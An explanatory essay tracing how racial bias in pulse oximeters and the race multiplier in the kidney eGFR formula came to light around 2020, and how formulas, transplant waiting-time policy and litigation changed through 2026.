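At the start of 2020, few American hospitals had dropped the race multiplier, and few doctors knew that oximeters could read too high on dark skin. By February 2021, several hospital systems had removed the multiplier, the two main American kidney organizations had set up a task force to review it, and the FDA had warned the public about oximeters. The Covid-19 pandemic and the protests after the murder of George Floyd both contributed to these changes, the pandemic more for oximeters and the protests more for the kidney formula.

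### Readings that did not match

In the spring of 2020, Detroit's hospitals overflowed with Covid patients, and some, many of them Black, went to the University of Michigan hospital in Ann Arbor. Michael Sjoding, a lung and intensive-care specialist there, noticed that the oximeter sometimes showed an acceptable value when arterial blood contained too little oxygen. He describes this in WCLK's *Devices Used In COVID-19 Treatment Can Give Errors For Patients With Dark Skin* (2020), an NPR report. A single mismatch proves little, since a working oximeter can be several points off for any patient. To see a pattern, someone had to think of comparing patients by race, and Sjoding had not learned of the problem in his training as a lung doctor, according to the news site Bridge Michigan.

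Other doctors had suspected problems with pulse oximeters but had no data. Gopal Allada, an intensive-care doctor in Oregon, told the Salem Reporter that he and his colleagues had suspected that skin color affected the readings but didn't know by how much. Mark Hamed, who ran an emergency department in rural Michigan, told Bridge Michigan that he and other doctors distrusted the readings but did not connect the errors to race. They moved the clip from the finger to the ear to get better readings.

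### An anthropologist's search

Amy Moran-Thomas, an MIT anthropologist, was using an oximeter at home after Covid spread through her household. Her husband could sleep only if she stayed up to watch his readings, which had once fallen into the 70s. Their doctor had told them to return to the hospital if the number dropped to 92 and stayed there. She began to wonder how a device that shines light through skin could work equally well on everyone, and found the San Francisco studies of 2005 and 2007 and Jubran and Tobin's 1990 study.

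Moran-Thomas then asked manufacturers, doctors, researchers and regulators whether anyone had fixed the problem. Her August 2020 *Boston Review* essay, *How a Popular Medical Device Encodes Racial Bias*, sums up many of the replies as "The errors haven't really been dealt with, but here's why it doesn't matter." Several companies referred her to a 2017 study that had found no racial bias in 35 infants, although it acknowledged disparities in adults. One large manufacturer said it had reassuring internal data, but only for one line of models. Nonin had tried to reduce the error in its devices in the 2000s. Textbooks from 2019 still cited Jubran and Tobin's result, yet several doctors told her they had never learned it.

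One intensive-care specialist said there was "usually" no way the error could affect care in her hospital, because staff consider much more than one number. That is reasonable for intensive care, where nurses watch patients closely and can check arterial blood. Moran-Thomas's visit to an emergency department shows why it doesn't apply everywhere. She arrived struggling to breathe, with a reading of 91. Staff told her that around 90 might mean she needed oxygen, but 91 meant wait and see. They didn't draw arterial blood, and later sent her home. She is White, and the decision turned out well, but a Black patient with the same reading might have had a true saturation low enough to need oxygen.

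Some rules leave even less room for judgment. Moran-Thomas points out that Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, would pay for oxygen at home at a reading of 88 or 89 but not at 90. Hospitals also feed oximeter readings into software that predicts which patients will get worse, and the software cannot take into account that a patient looks ill.

The essay connected old papers to a device that people were now buying for $20, and established that the companies could not show they had solved the problem. It contained no new measurements. According to the Salem Reporter, Sjoding read it after noticing the discrepancies on his ward, and he and his colleagues then decided to check the records systematically.

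### The Michigan study

Sjoding and his colleagues published their results in December 2020 as a short letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used pairs of oximeter readings and arterial blood measurements taken within ten minutes of each other. One set of 10,789 pairs came from 1,333 White and 276 Black adults who received extra oxygen at the University of Michigan hospital between January and July 2020, whether or not they had Covid. The other set of 37,308 pairs came from intensive-care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

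The researchers then took every pair of readings in which the oximeter showed 92% to 96% and counted how often the true saturation was below 88%.

| | Michigan, 2020 | 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients: readings of 92–96% | 749 | 939 |
| True saturation below 88% | 88 (11.7%) | 160 (17.0%) |
| White patients: readings of 92–96% | 2,778 | 8,795 |
| True saturation below 88% | 99 (3.6%) | 546 (6.2%) |

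Occult hypoxemia was about three times as common in Black patients as in White patients in both sets. Poor circulation can also disturb an oximeter, but it did not explain the difference. After the researchers adjusted the Michigan figures for age, sex and a score for how well the heart and circulation were working, the rates were 11.4% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

They also measured how well the oximeter ranked patients. When one blood sample had a saturation below 88% and another had a higher saturation, the oximeter gave a lower reading for the first about 84% of the time in Black patients and 89% in White patients. A constant error would not affect this ranking, so the lower figure suggests that the readings also scattered more in Black patients, as Jubran and Tobin had found, and that subtracting a fixed number would not have solved the problem.

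The percentages are shares of measurements, and some patients supplied many pairs, so the study doesn't support the Salem Reporter's statement that 11% to 17% of Black patients had hidden low oxygen. Doctors draw arterial blood mostly from patients they are worried about, so the rates would probably be lower on an ordinary ward. The researchers used race from hospital records instead of measuring skin color. Healthcare IT News' *Pulse oximeters may be less accurate for Black patients* notes that they did not name the manufacturers, so a hospital could not learn from the study whether its own oximeters were among the bad ones. The study also did not examine whether any patient had received worse treatment.

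These limits make the exact rates uncertain, but I would not expect them to produce a threefold difference in two separate sets of records.

The letter also showed the error at readings of 92% to 96%, when doctors often do nothing. Sjoding told Bridge Michigan that the earlier findings had seemed to matter mainly at very low saturations, when "you're going to act regardless of what the exact number is".

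### The FDA's warning

On January 28, 2021, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked the FDA to quickly review how accurate oximeters were across racial groups. *Senators Warren, Booker and Wyden Urge FDA to Address Concerns* (2021), from Warren's office, cites studies from 2005, 2007 and 2020, but not Jubran and Tobin's.

Three weeks later, on February 19, the FDA warned patients and health workers that the devices may be less accurate on dark skin. Its warning, *Pulse Oximeter Accuracy and Limitations* (2021), refers to Sjoding's "recent report." The agency must already have known about the problem, because it had been asking manufacturers since 2013 to include dark-skinned volunteers in their tests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also added the problem to its advice for doctors treating Covid, CBS News reported.

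In the FDA's announcement (2021), William Maisel, a senior official in its device center, encouraged people to pay close attention to all their symptoms, such as shortness of breath. This is sensible advice for someone who feels ill despite a reassuring reading, but it does little for patients with what doctors called "happy hypoxia". Those patients depended on the oximeter most because they didn't feel breathless even when their oxygen was dangerously low.

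The warning came quickly, but the senators had asked for a review. In August 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2022) complained that the FDA had still not answered their letter.

### Petitions and removals

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and protests against racism spread across the country. Medical students and young doctors turned their attention to the race multiplier. In Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?*, Jann Murray-García, a nursing professor at the University of California, Davis, says that "the eGFR was the medical students' George Floyd". The article describes petitions at leading medical schools, many of which set up task forces.

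At least one of these changes began before the protests. Students at the University of Washington began questioning the evidence for the multiplier in 2018, according to the university's Department of Global Health. The university announced its decision on May 29, four days after Floyd's death, and the change took effect on June 1. The process was evidently almost finished before the protests began.

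Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system in Boston, is a better example of their influence. BioSpace's *Experts Recommend Taking Race Out of the Equation for Kidney Disease* recounts that Mallika Mendu, the kidney specialist who had stopped using the multiplier with her own patients, abandoned it for the hospital in June, when students and residents began to protest. That month, doctors at M Health Fairview, a hospital system in Minnesota, formed a task force that later recommended removal. The system partly credits students and the racial justice movement for such reviews.

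Some senior specialists agreed with the students but worried about the consequences. Petitions at the University of California, San Francisco, reached the division chiefs of its hospitals. Chi-yuan Hsu, the chief of nephrology there, told Popular Science that he personally wanted race out of the equation. But he thought the multiplier made estimates more accurate for African Americans, and he expected removing it to do both good and harm.

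### Thirteen formulas

On June 17, 2020, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a review that made the kidney formula look less like an isolated case. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) listed 13 medical tools that adjusted their results for race. Leo Eisenstein had doubted the kidney formula's multiplier as a first-year student in Melanie Hoenig's class at Harvard. One tool on the list, a heart-failure score from the American Heart Association, added three points to the risk of any patient who was not Black, and the association gave no reason. A kidney-stone score also gave non-Black patients three extra points out of a possible 13, but a later test found that race did not predict stones.

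Vyas and colleagues accepted that the developers had followed "a defensible empirical logic" by looking for variables that correlated with an outcome, as race often did. They thought the mistake was to put that correlation into a tool for treating individuals without knowing what race stood for. They proposed that doctors ask whether the evidence for an adjustment is robust, whether a plausible cause justifies it, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities.

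The evidence for the kidney multiplier is fairly good, at least for Americans, but the causal explanation is weak. Its effect on inequities depends on which decision a doctor is making. Vyas and colleagues argued that while the cause is uncertain, doctors should prefer practices that may reduce inequities. This argument supports removing the multiplier for transplant referrals, but the case for removing it is much less clear for drugs that a lower eGFR would rule out.

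The review had political effects within months. AAMC reported that the chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee had called on medical associations to correct the misuse of race in such formulas. In its reply that October, the American Psychiatric Association (2020) repeated almost word for word the review's distinction between using race to describe health statistics and using it to guide treatment.

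The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force in July 2020. They still described the existing formula as reliable and accurate, but objected that race is a social category and that the formula ignored diversity within racial groups. Tod Ibrahim, the society's executive vice president, told AAMC that the discussion had been going on for a long time, but that the pandemic and the country's willingness to confront racism made it necessary to speed it up. In March 2021, before the task force had finished its final recommendations, the two organizations said that kidney function equations should not include race, according to UC Davis Health (2021).

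### First estimates of harm

Between October 2020 and January 2021, researchers published estimates of how many patients the multiplier affected. They all recalculated eGFR without the multiplier and counted the patients who crossed a cut-off. Removing it lowers a 2009 formula result between 30 and 34.8 to below 30, and one between 20 and 23.2 to below 20. These counts show how many patients would get a different label, but not whether the new label is more accurate or whether doctors would act on it.

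Ahmed, Mendu and colleagues, including Cameron Nutt, whose question had started the discussion at Harvard, examined the records of 56,845 patients with kidney disease at Mass General Brigham. Without the multiplier, 743 of the 2,225 Black patients (33%) would have moved to a more severe stage, according to I.M. Matters (2020), a newsletter for internists. The number who would have moved from stage 3 to stage 4, which begins below an eGFR of 30, was 167, or 7.5% of the Black patients in the study. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Study Reveals the Influence of Race Correction in Kidney Disease Care* (2020) describes them as a quarter of Black patients, but they were a quarter of a subgroup of 687.

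The most widely quoted result was that 64 patients would have met the criteria for transplant referral without the multiplier, and doctors had referred none of them. Their official eGFR was above the limit, so one would expect few referrals. To blame the multiplier, one would also have to know how often the same doctors referred Black patients whose official result was below the limit. The hospital cautioned that the result came from a single system with relatively few Black patients.

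*Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* (2021), first published online in December 2020, estimated the national effects of that change. James Diao, a third-year medical student at Harvard, and colleagues recalculated kidney function for more than 9,500 Black participants in a federal health survey, using 18 years of data, and applied clinical guidelines and Medicare rules to the results. The table combines figures from Harvard Medical School and AJMC, a medical news outlet.

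| For Black adults in the United States | Estimated effect of removing the multiplier |
|---|---|
| Share with chronic kidney disease | From 14.9% to 18.4%, nearly 1 million more people |
| Existing disease reclassified as more severe | 1.2 million people |
| Eligible for the transplant list | From 0.66% to 0.71%, up to 14,000 more people |
| No longer eligible to donate a kidney | Another 2.1%, up to 560,000 people |
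| Advised to take a lower dose of ACE inhibitors, a blood pressure drug | 54% more people |
| Possibly ineligible for metformin and some newer diabetes drugs | 28% more people |

For every person who became eligible for a transplant, 40 would no longer be allowed to donate. This ratio exaggerates the harm because very few of the 560,000 would ever have offered a kidney. But most living donors are relatives, so losing even a few could matter to Black patients who need a kidney. The drug figures are also upper limits. Arjun Manrai, the senior author, expected that doctors might leave patients on drugs they tolerated well and monitor them more closely. And the survey tested people only once, whereas a diagnosis requires a low result to last three months.

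Both sides in the earlier dispute now had numbers for the effects they had warned about.

### Two years to a transplant list

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, estimated how long the multiplier delayed transplant eligibility. They used yearly blood tests from 1,616 Black Americans with kidney disease whose eGFR was at least 20 at the start. During the study, 462 of them fell below 20 when eGFR was calculated with the multiplier, compared with 589 when it was calculated without it. The multiplier lengthened the median time to reach that point by 1.9 years, from 12.0 to 13.9.

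Most of this delay follows from arithmetic. The participants' average eGFR began at about 44, and a fall to 20 over 13.9 years is about 1.7 points a year. When the formula without the multiplier gives 20, the one with it gives 23.2, and losing the remaining 3.2 points at that rate takes about 1.9 years. The delay would be shorter for someone whose kidneys were failing faster, though that patient might also have less time to spare.

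Zelnick and colleagues could not tell which participants were otherwise healthy enough for a transplant. They also calculated eGFR from cystatin C, with no race term, and found practically the same delay as with the creatinine formula that included the multiplier. By the cystatin C estimate, 448 people fell below 20. This is evidence against treating the whole 1.9 years as an error caused by race. But cystatin C is not a good standard either, because its estimates were on average 5.6 points too high in participants with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. The delay was real for patients, but the study could not establish how much of it was unjustified.

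Hospitals could act without waiting for an answer because the national criteria for the transplant list did not specify how to estimate GFR. A transplant center could already use the result without the multiplier, as Beth Israel had done since 2017.

### Why 2020

New evidence played little part in the decisions about the kidney formula. Before any of these three estimates appeared, the University of Washington and Mass General Brigham had removed the multiplier and the kidney organizations had formed their task force. The review by Vyas and colleagues contained no new measurements of kidney function, and most of the foreign studies that had found the multiplier inaccurate were already several years old.

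For oximeters, new evidence mattered more, because Sjoding's study was far larger than Jubran and Tobin's and covered readings that doctors considered safe. But researchers could have produced much of it earlier. The records from 178 hospitals dated from 2014 and 2015 and had been freely available to researchers since 2018. They showed a higher rate of occult hypoxemia than the Michigan records did. Researchers had lacked a reason to compare Black and White patients.

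Covid gave people a reason to pay attention to the oximeter flaw by raising the stakes. Hospitals now used oximeter readings to help decide who got a bed, and people at home used them to decide whether to seek care. The flaw had mainly concerned anesthetists and lung specialists, but now it also concerned anyone who had bought an oximeter. The stakes for kidney patients had not changed in the same way, since the kidney formula had already affected transplant referrals and drug doses for twenty years.

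The main change for the kidney formula was that institutions found it harder to stay silent. Before 2020, a hospital that kept the multiplier was following national guidelines and did not have to explain why. After Floyd's murder, hospital leaders had to answer petitions from their own students and residents, and medical associations had to answer Congress. Beth Israel's example had persuaded few hospitals in three years, but several acted or began reviews within weeks in the summer of 2020. Some, like the University of Washington and Vanderbilt, would have changed anyway, so the protests probably sped up a change already under way.

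The protests also drew attention to the oximeter findings. Sjoding told Bridge Michigan that the Black Lives Matter movement had made the data, and the weaknesses of earlier research, stand out more clearly. But a petition could not correct the oximeters a hospital already owned, and the same devices stayed in use after the FDA's warning.

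## Replacing the kidney equation, 2021–2026

By early 2021, some American hospitals were removing race from eGFR, but in incompatible ways. Most of them gave every patient the lower result, while Beth Israel printed a range. The laboratory at San Francisco General printed both results, labeled "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, told Titus (2021) that a small group had lobbied the laboratory for this change without others knowing, and that it "stereotyped ethnic groups even more".

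In September 2021 the task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, which Powe led with Cynthia Delgado, recommended one new formula for the whole country. Laboratories could program it immediately, but in 2026 some patients still get results from older formulas. Transplant centers also had to calculate how much waiting time their patients had lost because of the race multiplier, and restore it.

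### How the task force chose

The task force worked for ten months, heard from 97 experts and took testimony from about 450 patients, students, clinicians and others. It started with 26 ways of estimating GFR, some with race and some without, and narrowed them to five. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, lists the criteria: whether laboratories had access to a standardized test, how hard the switch would be, the diversity of the study participants behind each formula, its accuracy against measured GFR, the consequences for care and research, and how well it served patients. The diversity criterion ruled out many candidates, since seven of the 12 approaches without race came from studies with no Black participants.

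The quickest option was to delete the race multiplier from the 2009 formula, as most of the hospitals that acted early had done. The task force instead chose a formula that the CKD-EPI group had refitted without race. Lesley Inker, who led the refitting, and Powe both belonged to the task force and to CKD-EPI, so the task force was partly judging its own members' work. But CKD-EPI published detailed test results, and they are not especially favorable to the new formula.

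### The 2021 formula

Inker and colleagues went back to the 8,254 people behind the 2009 formula and ran the regression without a race term. It then had to fit one curve to everybody, which changed the other constants slightly:

eGFR = 142 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

As before, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, but α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. For the man of 55 with a creatinine of 3.6 in the earlier example, the result is

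142 × 4^−1.200 × 0.9938^55 = 142 × 0.189 × 0.710 ≈ 19.1

The 2009 formula gave him 20.8 if his chart recorded him as Black and 17.9 if it did not. The new formula gives him 19.1 regardless of race, so he can start gaining waiting time for a transplant. Under the new formula, he would have reached the limit of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.5, compared with 3.3 for White patients and 3.7 for Black patients under the old one. A White man like him whose eGFR falls by 3 points a year now qualifies about five months later than before.

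Inker's group tested the formulas on 4,050 people from 12 other studies, 14.3% of them Black. Titus gives the median errors in points and the share of people each formula put in the correct stage of kidney disease.

| | 2009 formula | 2009 formula, multiplier deleted | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black participants: median error | 3.7 too high | 7.1 too low | 3.6 too low |
| Black participants: correct stage | 63% | 59% | 62% |
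| Other participants: median error | 0.5 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |
| Other participants: correct stage | 69% | 69% | 67% |

In these studies the old formula overestimated Black participants' GFR, so its multiplier was too large. Deleting the multiplier made the formula underestimate their GFR by more than it had overestimated it. With the new formula, 87% of estimates for Black participants fell within 30% of measured GFR, up from 85%, but for everyone else the share fell from 89% to 86%. Melanie Hoenig, who had led the change at Beth Israel, considered the new formula an improvement on average, but said of the stage figures that "none of these numbers are actually very good".

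The new formula's errors are about equally large for Black patients and everyone else but run in opposite directions, leaving a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 3.2 points with the multiplier and 7.6 with the multiplier deleted. Compared with deleting the multiplier, refitting the formula barely narrowed the gap and moved part of the error from Black patients to everyone else.

The position of the new curve depended on who was in the data. Black people made up 31.5% of the participants, so the curve lies about a third of the way from the old non-Black curve to the old Black one. If the data had matched the US population, which is only about 13% Black, the new curve would have been closer to the old non-Black one, and more of the error would have been in Black patients' estimates.

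### Objections to the new formula

Paul Williams of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory argues in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* that under the old formulas, Black and other patients with the same measured GFR got the same treatment. Inker's test results support him in part, since the errors for the two groups were closer together with the multiplier than without it. Supporters of the new formula want patients with the same age, sex and creatinine to get the same result. If Black patients have higher creatinine on average at the same GFR, no formula based on creatinine alone can meet both demands. More data on creatinine would not settle which kind of equality matters more.

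Williams also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis of chronic kidney disease under the new formula. For example, the eGFR of a 65-year-old White man with a creatinine of 1.3 rises from 57 to 61, and laboratories flag only results below 60. Since the old formula was nearly right on average for people like him, many of these 5.51 million probably do have a GFR below 60. Most presumably have mild disease, but finding mild disease was a main reason laboratories began printing eGFR.

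Concerns about drug doses and kidney donors are still valid, though weaker than in 2020. The alarming estimates from that time, such as 560,000 Black adults no longer eligible to donate a kidney, assumed that hospitals would delete the multiplier, lowering a Black patient's result by 14%. The refitted formula lowers it by about 10%. It also raises everyone else's result, so some patients may get too much of a drug that the kidneys remove, and some potential donors will look healthier than they are.

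European laboratories had less reason to switch. Many of them already left out the multiplier, and most of their patients are White. By Inker's figures, the new formula would have replaced an average error of 0.5 points for most of these patients with one of 3.9. Many European specialists prefer a formula from the European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC), which compares a patient's creatinine with Q, the typical value for healthy people of the same sex in the local population. For adults over 40 with creatinine above Q, it is

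eGFR = 107.3 × (creatinine/Q)^−1.132 × 0.990^(age − 40)

With the usual European Q of 0.9 for men, the 65-year-old's estimate is 55, six points lower than with the American formula. The estimate for the man with a creatinine of 3.6 is 19.2, almost the same as before. The choice of formula therefore seems to matter more for diagnosing early disease than for transplants.

*Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* (2025) notes that researchers have validated the EKFC formula in the United States with American values of Q. But a laboratory that used different Q values for Black and White patients would be adjusting for race again. If it used a single Q, it would have to average over the two groups, as Inker's group did.

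### Cystatin C

The task force's second recommendation was to use cystatin C much more, especially to confirm a low creatinine-based estimate of kidney function. Nearly all the body's cells make this protein at a fairly steady rate, so its level depends less on muscle than creatinine does, but obesity, inflammation, smoking and steroid drugs can distort it. Because mostly different things distort creatinine, a formula that uses both markers is more accurate than one that uses either alone. Inker's group found that the combination also left a smaller difference in error between Black and other participants, so a second blood test could reduce the error that refitting the creatinine formula had only shifted between groups.

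But few hospitals could run the cystatin C test. Greg Miller, a pathologist on the task force, estimated in 2021 that about 2% of American laboratories ran it themselves. The figure was 7% in the College of American Pathologists' survey, probably because the survey included fewer small laboratories. Everywhere else, software had to combine a creatinine result from one laboratory with a cystatin C result from another.

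It was also unclear who needed the cystatin C test. Powe asked whether hospitals should run it on everybody or only when creatinine left doubt. Delgado thought creatinine was enough for the 85% of Americans without chronic kidney disease. Inker gave the example of a patient with an eGFR of about 50 but no protein in the urine and no risk factors, who would benefit because the test can show whether the disease is real. Hoenig suggested measuring cystatin C once and then following creatinine.

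These are sensible ways to limit the cost, but they also keep the number of tests low, so laboratories have little reason to buy the equipment. In *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026), clinicians from three health systems describe their current practice. The San Francisco VA Medical Center reports results from creatinine, cystatin C and both together. MultiCare, in Washington State, lets clinicians decide whether to order the second test. Cook County Health in Chicago had to consider the price, because 20% to 30% of its patients pay for their own care.

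### Laboratories change over

The Department of Veterans Affairs told all its laboratories to use the new formula by April 1, 2022, and most reported that they had. Elsewhere, each laboratory decided for itself. The College of American Pathologists surveyed 6,317 laboratories in March 2022, and 68% replied. Robeznieks reports in *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* that 76.9% of respondents knew of the new formulas and 30.3% had adopted them. Of the rest, 21.6% planned to switch before July and another 10.7% by the end of the year. If they all did, slightly more than half of the respondents would have used the new formula by then. The national share was probably lower, because the survey missed many small laboratories, where adoption was less common.

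This was fast for the field. The 2009 formula had reached only 4% of laboratories after two years and 31% after ten, while its successor reached about 31% in six months. Nobody had campaigned for the 2009 formula, but the 2021 change followed a year of petitions to hospitals. Two national organizations recommended it, and the College urged its members to adopt it "as quickly as feasible".

Getting the last laboratories to switch is harder. In BioSpace's *New Report*, an undated press release, the National Kidney Foundation said that many large laboratories had switched, but that it wanted all of them to. David Jones, the Harvard historian and psychiatrist who coauthored the 2020 review of race in medical formulas, told For The Record that he had expected convincing people to be the hard part. He then found that a recommendation only starts the process, because each of the country's more than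 6,000 hospitals must decide individually.

Miller said the laboratory mainly had to program the new formula. Preparing doctors took more work, partly because a patient's eGFR could jump when the formula changed even though their kidneys had not. At MultiCare, nurse practitioner Venita Schandorf first approached the diversity committee and the laboratory. She then needed agreement from kidney specialists, endocrinologists and emergency doctors, and finally from several executive committees. At Cook County, where most patients are Black or Latino, nobody opposed the change, but doctors had to explain to some patients why they suddenly had chronic kidney disease.

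McGovern reports that some bedside analyzers can't easily be updated from the older formulas. The clinicians advise treating results from these analyzers as provisional and sending a sample to the main laboratory at least once a year. So in October 2026, five years after the recommendation, a patient's result could still depend on which machine processed the blood.

### Drug doses

Pharmacists mostly kept using Cockcroft and Gault's formula from 1976:

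clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), × 0.85 for women

The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine per minute, without scaling the result to a standard body size. For the man with a creatinine of 3.6, a weight of 80 kilograms gives about 26 milliliters per minute. His eGFR of 19.1 is scaled, so to compare the two, we multiply it by his body surface area and divide by 1.73, which gives about 22 if he is 175 centimeters tall. If a drug requires a lower dose below 25, he would get the lower dose based on his eGFR but not based on Cockcroft-Gault.

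In January 2025, a National Kidney Foundation consensus document recommended race-free eGFR for decisions about medication (Healio, *National Kidney Foundation consensus*, 2025). On June 1, 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations called for a national switch from Cockcroft and Gault's formula to the 2021 formula, adjusted for body surface area. In July the foundation announced a network to help health systems make the change.

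The foundation presents this as a move away from sorting patients into two racial categories, which is a poor argument because Cockcroft and Gault's formula never did that. Its better reasons are that the formula was based on data from 249 men, that it predates standardized creatinine tests, and that pharmacists disagree about which body weight to enter. But many dose recommendations rest on studies that used the formula, so pharmacists have some reason to be cautious. At MultiCare, concern about doses led the pharmacy's leaders to resist even the change in laboratory reports.

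### Giving back waiting time

The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a private nonprofit, manages the transplant waiting list under a federal contract. On July 27, 2022, the national transplant network banned eGFR formulas that included race (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). Centers could use any other formula.

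The ban did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. A second policy, effective January 5, 2023, therefore required every center to notify the patients on its list and search for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier. If an old blood test showed that a candidate would have, the center had to apply to correct that candidate's waiting time. Centers had a year to complete this process. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, describes this attempt to undo the harm as the first of its kind.

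By June 2025, 21,119 Black transplant candidates had gained waiting time, according to BlackDoctor.pro's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*. That is 37% of the 56,344 in a study by researchers from three Boston hospitals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the median gain as 1.7 years, close to the 1.9-year delay that Zelnick and colleagues estimated in 2021. The total gain was 51,061, presumably in years, which makes the average about 2.4 years. Dexter Welch, a patient in Tennessee, gained far more than the median, getting back 2,417 days (about 6.6 years) after his hospital found a test from 2011.

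The Boston researchers compared transplant rates before and after January 2023. Mass General Brigham reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, whether they were listed before or after starting dialysis. epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) calls the increase short-term. One would expect a temporary rise, since the credit moved many people up the list at about the same time and added no kidneys from deceased donors. Something else that changed in early 2023 could also have contributed.

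The effect on individual patients could be large. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported several of their stories in *Is the patient Black?* (Durham, 2025). At two Philadelphia hospitals, 405 patients received waiting-time credit, and 122 of them had a transplant sooner because of it. Pooja Singh, who heads the kidney division there, said these patients would have got a kidney anyway, but possibly a year or two later. Jazmin Evans had been on dialysis for four years when she learned about the multiplier from a letter in March 2023. The credit raised her waiting time to about eight years, and she received a kidney that July.

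Craig Merritt, who was on waiting lists at several centers, heard about the policy in 2023, but one center didn't tell him until November 3 that his credited waiting time had doubled. He had a transplant three days later. While he was waiting, surgeons had removed one of his kidneys because of cancer. It was reasonable to give hospitals a year to search old files and complete the paperwork, but a year is a long time for someone on dialysis.

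Many patients got no time back. In the first year, centers modified only 32% of Black candidates' listings, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Some of the other candidates had not lost time, since kidneys can fail too quickly for the multiplier to matter. But the policy relied on old test results, and WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney* describes staff searching for records that were years old. Someone who rarely saw a doctor before their kidneys failed could have lost just as much time but have no test results to prove it. The policy also could not help patients who had died or had never reached the list, and Durham found that no database counts them.

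### Randall v. UNOS

Anthony Randall, a Black patient in Los Angeles, sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in April 2023. According to his complaint, Cedars-Sinai had called him in for a kidney in December 2022. He prepared for surgery and waited 17 hours without food or drink, then learned that he was the alternate and the kidney had gone to someone else. Nobody had yet corrected his waiting time, and he argued that with the correct time he would have had a kidney by then. He received a kidney after filing the suit.

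In March 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California let the main discrimination claims proceed in *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center*, including one under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in programs that receive federal financial assistance. The judge dismissed Randall's request for an order to change the practice because Randall had already received his transplant. UNOS argued that Randall had sued too late, since he should have known of the injury when his waiting time began. The judge replied that Randall knew he was waiting, but not that anyone had delayed him.

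Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reported in February that the judge was considering whether Randall could sue on behalf of other patients. *Kidney Transplant*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm, Keller Rohrback, says she partly allowed this on March 25, 2026, and an appeals court then refused to hear the defendants' appeal. These rulings let the claims go forward but don't decide whether UNOS discriminated. The firm filed another class action in Washington State in July.

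Other courts disagree about whether Title VI applies to UNOS. Welch also sued, and Midpage's *Welch v. United Network* (2025) summarizes a Tennessee ruling that federal payments to UNOS are compensation for contract work, not financial assistance. UNOS therefore won on the Title VI claim, although discrimination claims against Welch's hospital survived. A year after the Tennessee ruling, a Georgia judge allowed a Black veteran's Title VI suit against UNOS to proceed, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al* (2024).

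Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that in September 2026 UNOS asked a court to dismiss a proposed class action, arguing that its policy had been "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function. The national criteria had left the method open, but the transplant network banned the multiplier in 2022 and could presumably have done so years earlier.

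## The slow correction of pulse oximeters, 2021–2026

From September 2021, a laboratory could correct its kidney results by programming a new formula. Hospitals had no similar way to correct their oximeters, and the FDA had only advised them to be careful. Over the next five years, researchers linked the oximeter error to delays in treatment, and the FDA drafted a much stricter test for new devices. The draft was still not final in October 2026, and the final version will not require anyone to replace the oximeters hospitals already use.

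### Delays in Covid treatment

Sjoding's 2020 study showed that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients, but it did not show whether those patients received worse care. Covid made this easier to study because patients generally became eligible for drugs such as dexamethasone when their oxygen saturation fell to about 94%.

Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry*, started with 1,216 Covid patients at five Johns Hopkins hospitals who had both oximeter readings and arterial blood tests. Relative to White patients, the oximeter read 1.2 points higher in Black patients, 1.1 in Hispanic patients and 1.7 in Asian patients, although only 63 patients were Asian. Occult hypoxemia occurred in 28.5% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients.

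The researchers then used these errors to estimate the true saturation of a separate group of patients. They found 1,903 whose estimated saturation had reached 94% or less before the oximeter showed it or anyone gave them oxygen. Doctors never recognized that 451 of them were eligible for treatment, and 247 of those were Black. Among patients whose eligibility was recognized, Black patients had waited a median of one hour longer than White patients. Some of this difference comes from the method, because the model took race into account and assigned Black patients a lower true saturation at the same reading, so their wait was counted from an earlier time.

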